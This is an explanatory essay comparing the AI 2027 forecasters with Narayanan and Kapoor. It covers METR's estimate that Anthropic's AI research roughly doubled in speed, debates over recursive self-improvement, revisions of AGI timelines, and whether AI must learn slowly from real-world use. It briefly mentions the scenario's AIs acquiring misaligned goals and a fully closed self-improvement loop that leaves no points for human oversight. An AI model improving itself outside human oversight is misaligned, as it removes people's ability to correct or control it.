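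Alexander responded briefly in the AI Futures Project reply. He understood Narayanan and Kapoor to be admitting that AI research was moving very fast by every available measure, and objecting only that it might one day get stuck. He agreed that conformity was a risk, as in any field.

The citation study deserves a little more weight than that, but it is weak evidence about automated research. AI that reads everything could help if new ideas get lost because people can read only so many papers. But if the cause is researchers copying what already works, thousands of copies of one model could make things worse. Either way, this herding mainly holds back new approaches, and a company can improve its AI a great deal with its existing one.

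Until November 2026, outsiders had little data on whether an AI company's progress had sped up. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

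METR's main measure was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

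This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the released models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

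The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Readers cannot see the reasons for the 80% guess. The finding that progress has sped up is therefore better supported than the finding that AI is the cause.

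Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two headline numbers into an AI-driven factor of 1.7. This matches 2 to the power of 0.8, about 1.74, which assumes that the effects of AI and the other causes multiply. Counting 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference. They calculated that a factor of 1.7 put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

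This surprised the forecasters. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. That speedup is still well short of their first milestone, the superhuman coder. If algorithms account for half of progress, it corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 2.4 on algorithms alone, about half of what they assigned to that milestone.

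Doubling the overall rate of progress nonetheless implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour, which Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the report and saw only the public version. Training compute contributes to progress too, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimated that the speed-up would need to be around ten times by now.

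Other estimates differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress would require speeding up labour about five times, or about eight times on the forecasters' model. Anthropic's staff informally told the company that its internal models gave them a twelvefold boost. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

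Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor seems to have replied publicly to METR by early December 2026, but Narayanan's comments on Anthropic's chart, written before METR's report, suggest what he might say. He distinguished delegating tasks from automating them, automating tasks from faster progress, and faster progress from an intelligence explosion. He also argued that scientific progress can be measured only in retrospect, so people pursue productivity instead. METR partly addressed this by measuring how good the models were rather than how much code people wrote or how many experiments they ran. But it largely used tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

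### Whether the speed-up compounds

An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster, even though good ideas get harder to find. A company whose research has doubled in speed could instead stay at double speed. Cotra calculates that just to hold the faster pace without extra growth in compute, AI has to boost research labour by more and more over time.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thought METR's findings strongly supported the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He thought they moderately supported the further claim that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. People often conflate the two claims.

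He breaks the loop into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Recent experience suggests that the link from better AI to labour is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour. The link from effort to better AI also looks somewhat stronger, since part of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected. One example is progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

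Davidson learned least about the link between labour and total effort, where compute might be the bottleneck. A doubling of progress rules out the view, which he had heard from economists, that limited compute holds back progress almost immediately, but not that it does so later, which he had always considered more plausible. He also suggested that many of the best algorithms might work only at larger training scales, in which case researchers short of compute would run out of things to discover. METR reported no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement.

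Compute limits are a more serious problem for the forecasters' argument than most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Regulation and cautious customers can delay the use of AI in a hospital. The AI companies face few such barriers to adopting their own models, as Alexander argued, but they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, wrote in their essay that AI development already relied heavily on AI. They expected its role to keep growing gradually, with no single moment at which someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They also warned that what looks like one remaining step towards AGI may turn out to be many, because each time researchers master a benchmark, they find that more remains to be done than they had thought. For example, there may be no single breakthrough that lets AI learn from few examples in every setting.

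The AI 2027 forecasters agree that self-improvement has no single starting moment, since they too expect progress to be continuous, though very steep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also accepts this, but thinks it still makes sense to speak of a point where self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest. Both accounts are therefore compatible with gradual progress. The rate at which the multiplier grows would distinguish them, but one estimate of about 2 cannot establish that rate.

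The false summits objection is better because it gives a reason to expect each round of research to be harder than it first looks. But the forecasters expect automated researchers to work on those harder problems too. If AI keeps improving at research as fast as METR's findings suggest, unsolved problems would slow it only if they got harder faster than the AI got better. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz, who is alarmed by the same evidence, puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

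### From better researchers to superintelligence

Narayanan gave his fullest answer to the last step in his keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning on 9 July 2026. He said it was "a little bit silly" to treat superintelligence as a near-automatic consequence of self-improvement. He distinguished four things that people tend to merge, none of which, he said, implies any of the others: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He compared the AI community to explorers who use one name for all the islands of Hawaii, which does no harm until they get close and have to decide where to land.

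The term "recursive self-improvement" is ambiguous. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only proposed many small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan called this glorified hyperparameter search, after the routine tuning of a model's settings, which researchers automated years ago. At the other extreme, the AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into improving AI. Only something close to this second case would start the process the forecasters describe.

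Even then, he argued, the obstacles to superintelligence would be external, like the clinical trials that any cancer cure must pass. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously and thinks companies can achieve it, but he isn't very worried about it because he doesn't expect any lab milestone to suddenly end human work. He expects AI researchers to shift from building systems to evaluating them, much as sailors moved from rowing to navigation.

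Narayanan's distinctions are useful, and he is right that self-improvement does not logically entail superintelligence, but the forecasters are making a causal claim. A company with many thousands of tireless AI researchers, each better than any person, could set them to work on creativity, reliability or whatever else its models lacked. To refute this, Narayanan would have to show that such research would not fix these shortcomings. His hypotheses about human representations begin to make that case but do not prove it.

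The two sides also judge superintelligence by different standards. The forecasters mean an ability to do cognitive tasks, which an AI could have before anyone let it run a clinical trial. Narayanan is thinking of what an AI could accomplish in the world, where the trial would still take years. The external bottlenecks he describes are therefore a good reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but a weaker reason to doubt that a company could build an AI that is better than its own scientists at designing cures.

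He makes an exception for a fully closed loop, which would leave no points at which people could oversee the process. He thinks regulating such a loop is more important and more tractable than regulating superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses.

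## How the scenario's forecasts have fared

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the forecasters' most likely year for AGI, but many readers took it for a firmer prediction. The most likely year is the one with the highest probability, while the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail, as AGI forecasts usually do, because AGI cannot arrive before today but might take decades longer than expected. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. Their most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

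The forecasters' own estimates have this lopsided shape. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop coding with AI. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

Writing a story pushes the dates earlier still. Authors who write one period at a time and always choose the most likely next event tend to leave out delays, because each particular delay is unlikely even when some delay is almost certain. They also have to invent details. Lifland said on AXRP that the group tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions, such as government involvement and whether the AIs would be misaligned. He recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the specific goals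 that the AIs acquire in the story.

In January 2026 the forecasters complained that several newspapers had misreported them. The *Guardian* had run the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that some articles implied the group had been confident about 2027, and that others compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. It also says that some attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the project's website that came from Lifland's more cautious settings. The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. In a comment on the clarification, one of them said that they had written to each publication and that the only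 one that replied had denied any error. The *Guardian*'s headline exaggerated a real change, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### The medians since publication

The forecasters have changed the milestones they report, so readers can easily compare the wrong dates. The Automated Coder is a somewhat weaker milestone than the original forecast's superhuman coder. In this table, AGI means what the forecasters now call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

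| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
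| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The April figures for AGI come from subtracting a year and a half, the amount by which both men said their forecasts had moved. In November the group gave ranges for AGI instead of medians, and put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

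Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the AI Futures Project had found mistakes in its forecasting model, and then to 2035 as the group developed a new one. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI had since improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This judgement about one impressive model accounts for some of the change in his date.

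The later dates are also harder to compare with the earlier ones because the definition changed. In August the forecasters noticed that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. They decided that all their later forecasts would assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The November dates also assume this, so a negotiated pause in 2027 would not prove them wrong.

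The November revision was the most abrupt. Lifland and colleagues said their biggest single reason for it was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Their full model gave the earliest date, February 2027, and the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up gave the latest, mid-2028. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but worried that people were overreacting. He thought many of them were catching up with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting for months, and he warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast date a long way. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, for example, moved at least a year earlier between August and November.

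### The timelines model and its critics

The forecasters published a statistical model with the scenario to show why 2027 was plausible. One of its two methods extended a trend in time horizons, which METR measures by giving AI systems tasks of various lengths. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it would at first double every four and a half months. They gave a little under half the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a similar weight to steady doubling.

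In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this method in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showing that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65), so an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. On this curve, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder within four years. When a Reddit user cut the starting point in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that the forecasters had allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure, that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code, and that one of their arguments for the curve was actually an argument against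 it.

The forecasters disagreed with most of this in their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that an infinite time horizon makes sense because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. Steady doubling, they said, would never reach one. They also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes less new skill than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. They now think they should have given the superexponential curve more weight.

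This is a reasonable defence of a curve that bends upwards, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The date depends heavily on that figure. At 5%, the doubling times would add up to 90 months, and the curve would reach infinity in 2032 instead of around the end of 2028.

The forecasters accepted several corrections. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, and withdrew the argument that pointed the wrong way. The most important error titotal found was a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on research speed. Fixing it delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and a few the forecasters found themselves, moved this method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end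 of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

A shift of over two years is a serious correction, because much of the scenario's authority had come from this model. It undermined the forecasters' own opinions less. Lifland had distrusted the model from the start, and his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, close to the corrected model's result. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought that in several places it required too close a match with past data.

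The two sides of that exchange also disagreed about whether anyone should publish such models. titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that precise forecasts make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people have to rely on some view of when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to put a number on it, when they make decisions such as whether to start law school. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. That may be true for Lifland, who knew how much to discount the model's output, but a reader who saw only the graphs would not have known.

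In December 2025 the forecasters replaced their original model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. Like the old model, it is sensitive to whether time horizons grow superexponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the parameter governing this could by itself move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's has eight.

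By August the forecasters agreed that time horizons were a weak foundation, since nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version of the second method, Kokotajlo guessed that programmers with AI worked at twice their old speed, that the gain over their old speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean working at 20 times the old speed. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the old speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

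The three methods in the full model gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement should probably not count for much, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. A note to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, a measure that took ten months to reach the level it reached after six and a half months in the scenario would have a pace of 0.65.

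Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, which the forecasters summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the forecasters thought this method was a worse guide. They also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Three measures lagged noticeably:

- **Software benchmark.** On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in software, the scenario has the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%.
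- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The leading company in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October.
- **Research speed.** The forecasters' estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI making about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the forecasters doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the forecasters had circulated, which contained an error.

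To turn a pace into dates, the forecasters stretched the scenario's calendar. Its takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, takes up the whole of 2027. It therefore starts 21 months after publication in April 2025 and ends after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, the start comes after 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and the end after 33 ÷ 0.65, or about 51 months. This gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same sum for other paces gives these dates:

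| Pace relative to the scenario | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, and adjusting for this moved the estimated takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

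In July they added a note that the pace looked more like 75% on newer data. A fuller regrading in August gave 70% to 90%. Some of this rise came from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench. But some of it was real, because revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and, by the spring, the leading companies' valuations were close to its April 2026 figure of $1 trillion.

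### The measure that mattered most

Steve Newman objected to the aggregate score in his newsletter, Second Thoughts. He argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, and pointed out that the forecasters had given themselves only 17% on this measure. In his view, the 65% mostly reflected measures less directly related to what AI can do in the world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

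Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was so low because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably, but they later decided that it had not been. The speed-up had since grown at roughly the rate they predicted, but from a lower base. Lifland added that nobody can observe this quantity directly, so the grade compared one educated guess with another. Newman inserted two corrections in response.

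Their explanation is fair, but Newman was right to watch the size of the speed-up. An intelligence explosion depends on it, so a lower starting point means a later explosion even if the forecast growth rate is right.

By November it had moved from the bottom of the list to the top, five months ahead of the scenario on METR's figures. That reverses the conclusion readers might have drawn from the 17%, at least for Anthropic. It also casts doubt on stretching the scenario's timeline, since no one could have foreseen this change from either the 65% or the 75%. The November estimate is still partly a guess, though it is better informed than February's because METR had access to Anthropic.

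Another of Newman's readers wrote that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which AI improves much as before until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. A good grade for 2025 or 2026 therefore doesn't show that the second story will happen. Newman had written that the two camps' predictions don't diverge until strong AGI. When Lifland objected that careful observers should find evidence earlier, Newman changed this to say that they don't diverge "much" before that point.

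### Good on technology, bad on society

Narayanan and Kapoor look at the forecasters' record differently, citing Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which got the technology right and, as he conceded, society mostly wrong. For example, he has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared, though he told Newman's readers that this applied to the 2021 scenario and that *AI 2027* shows little propaganda by mid-2026.

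Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's social effects to be hard to foresee, and they give more recent examples in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, surprised most observers. The election manipulation that many had thought imminent had not happened as of September 2025.

The grading of *AI 2027* gives its critics some further support. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters name public attention to AI as their biggest quantitative error. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure. They also count much of the scenario's account of mid-2026 as a miss, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or devoted extensive resources to computing power, as the scenario predicted. Their forecast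 of the technical gap between the United States and China was closer. They predicted about six months, and one analysis estimated four.

The forecasting record doesn't divide neatly between technology and society, however. The forecasters got the SWE-bench score wrong, though it is a purely technical measure, and they were too cautious about revenue, which depends on the decisions of millions of customers. They seem to have trouble specifically with predicting what governments and the public will do. This matters a good deal for the scenario, because both its endings depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing.

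Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves rapidly, so they don't think a new model, good or bad, should change anyone's mind about their view. They thought that readers who came to agree with them after GPT-5's disappointing launch had also misunderstood the product. They said OpenAI had been trying to make its models easier to use. Almost a year after the company released its slower "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them, and GPT-5 raised their use sharply by choosing the right model automatically. They also questioned how good people's evidence had been if one product release could change their view of where AI was heading.

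Narayanan and Kapoor are right about single releases. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a related point, that someone who expects AGI late need not expect slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AGI is. But a sustained rise in the speed of AI research is different evidence from a launch. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong, and by that standard METR's findings should count at least a little against them.

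Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer measuring current AI capabilities to forecasting future ones. They plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. This would also put their own account to a harder test, because they could see whether the social obstacles they describe still slow change once the technology is ready.

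### A forecaster with a later date

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind shares many of the forecasters' assumptions, so his November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo is a useful comparison. Kokotajlo's odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 were over 50%. Patel put Erdil's at about 20%, though Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

Erdil attributed most of the gap to the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI recursively improves itself with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data. The improvement would continue through many orders of magnitude before it ran out, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil did not rule this out, but thought the evidence so far was too weak to justify high confidence in it. Kokotajlo said AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that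 progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He expected current weaknesses, such as the huge amounts of data models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, meaning he sees an even chance that it takes 14 years or more. He also sees a real chance of an explosion within three years. His forecast has the same long tail as the forecasters' own, so comparing only the medians makes the two men seem further apart than they are.

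Erdil and Kokotajlo differ more in their near-term forecasts. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year.

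## Whether AI must learn slowly from the real world

Erdil doubted that AI could improve itself very far without more chips and real data. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, and expect the speed of progress in most important work to depend on new learning from the real world. Narayanan wrote on a slide for a World Bank conference that "now AI needs to learn by doing," just after declaring that learning from the internet was over.

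"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world and seeing what happens. In consequential work, mistakes injure people or cost them money. A company therefore tries its system on a small scale, learns from the failures, expands only as far as the system's record justifies, and then repeats the process. In the essay's view, better methods don't make these rounds much shorter, so progress stays slow.

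AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, did not have to learn slowly from the real world. Given little more than the rules of chess and enough computing power, it played against itself, where losing did no harm, and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better technology lets them drive in more realistic conditions, and data from those drives improves the technology. But this loop has taken over two decades, because half-trained cars could injure people and no city would let a company release thousands of them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

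How long each round takes matters more than how cautiously its size is chosen. Starting from one car, a company needs 12 doublings to pass 4,000, about the size of Waymo's fleet. That takes 12 years at one doubling a year, but one year at one doubling a month. The forecasters reply, in effect, that a better learner could get through the rounds much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to safer work such as customer service. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from sharing the lessons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more hopeful about sharing, and suggests in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once AI can learn on the job as people do, copies working throughout the economy could pool their experience. He thinks this might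 produce an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms. Such pooling would depend heavily on whether customers let AI companies keep what the copies learn.

### Teenage drivers

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Any fundamental limit on how fast driving can be learned, he wrote, must therefore be a lenient one. He attributed the difference between people and current AI to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets from each example. In his view, people who expect decade-long loops assume that AI will never become more data-efficient than it is now, or at least never more so than people. The forecasters see no reason to assume this and expect data efficiency to improve along with other skills.

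The comparison understates how much the teenager has already learned. A 16-year-old has spent some 80,000 waking hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, with eyes and a brain that evolved for these tasks. Driving lessons add only the last part of the skill. But an AI need not repeat evolution or childhood if training on data that is easy to collect, such as video, gives it the same general grasp of the world. Ten hours at the wheel might then be enough for it too. The example therefore doesn't settle whether general training carries over to driving, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

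Better learning does less to remove a second difficulty, which is that even an AI that learned to drive in an afternoon would still have to earn the trust of regulators and passengers. Suppose human drivers kill someone once every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death, since at the human rate the chance of that happening by luck is about 5%. Teenagers don't have to pass such a test because people know roughly how they fail and one bad young driver can do only so much damage, whereas a software fault may be in every car of a fleet at once.

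### Drug trials, economic policy and chatbots

The same arithmetic applies to medicine. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and if the harm takes five years to appear, they have to follow those patients for five years. A brilliant AI could propose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, and it might understand biology well enough to predict the harm. But regulators would want to see many such predictions come true before relying on them, which would also take trials. Alexander's reply is much more convincing about learning a skill than about checking that a new treatment is safe.

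Economic policy is hard to learn from because a government that cuts taxes during a recession never finds out what would have happened if it had waited. A more data-efficient AI could learn more from the history of other countries, but it would often lack a comparable case. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

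Alexander treats social knowledge as a skill like any other. Some people advance social science by reading history and talking to others, and rarely by running formal experiments. He also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how data-efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful from them.

This is a better point than the one about teenagers. A chatbot company can run a real experiment on an enormous number of people by varying its answers at random and comparing the results, and most errors do little harm. It could soon learn which explanation of fractions children understand, but it would learn much less about whether a drug shrank a tumour, because patients don't reliably come back to report it. Chatbots therefore learn through use, as Narayanan and Kapoor say AI must, but their scale makes each round of learning short when the result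 shows up in the conversation.

Simulation has a similar limit. AlphaZero could learn chess from simulated games because the rules completely define the game. To simulate a city, programmers need to know what happens in cities, and the simulation will lack anything they didn't think to include.

### What would settle the question

In their *Asterisk* dialogue, Cotra and Narayanan discussed how to tell whether the speed limit was real. Narayanan thought AI could learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers wouldn't always have to write code for each one, but it would often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. Cotra said companies might get around this by training an AI on games, code and other simulated work until it became good at learning. Ten million rounds of video games might then reduce the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to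 10,000.

Narayanan and Cotra also differed over what AI agents lack. Narayanan described a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that agents can often do a task, but not dependably enough to be relied on. Cotra suspected that most of the gap came from one or two missing skills, chiefly noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If so, reliability might improve quickly once AI acquired them. Narayanan accepted that slow progress was only the most likely outcome, not a logical necessity.

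Besides transfer from simulations and AI companies' deference to their own systems, they discussed three developments that Narayanan said would sway him:

- **A skill from the lab.** Narayanan himself suggested this one, in which a company develops a real-world ability mostly without real-world practice. His examples included driving, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
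- **A slow but reliable agent.** Cotra asked him to suppose that a small team built an agent that could shop or plan a wedding dependably, but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would convince him, since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- **A general assistant.** Cotra also proposed an assistant that, by 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights without special preparation, and do it well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan agreed that this would significantly change his assessment.

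Cotra did not name an equally clear test for her own view. She agreed that transfer was one of their disagreements, and she wanted to see how AI companies used their systems internally. Her position implies that if AI kept needing huge amounts of practice for each new job, that would be evidence against her view. She said she would welcome that world, because harms would first appear in small forms and people would have many chances to deal with them.

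She also said the limit mainly restrains people who care about errors. People who use AI to cause harm don't wait for regulators or cautious customers, so she worried about where the first explosive consequences would occur rather than how long the last profession would hold out against AI. Narayanan thought the world was in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI. He said he could see a case for some kind of pause if a controlled trial found that AI could guide high school students through making smallpox and openly available models were not already as good.

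By late 2026, agents had come closest to passing these tests in software. In May, Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a "single prompt" for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that student operating systems are easy to find online, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. These agents are close to the slow but reliable agent that Cotra described, though a bug in a trial operating system hurts nobody, unlike a mistake in planning a wedding.

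The evidence on general assistants is weaker. Companies sell agents that send email and make bookings, but these agents may not do so reliably. AI Briefs' *Agents Score Higher but Fail the Same Way* (2026) summarises an evaluation of 14 models in which reliability did not improve in proportion to capability. It dates from February, and AI companies have since replaced many of their models, so it shows only that the gap was still there almost a year after the dialogue. Outsiders also can't easily test transfer because, as Cotra noted, they don't know what the models have practised on. As for deference, OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities.

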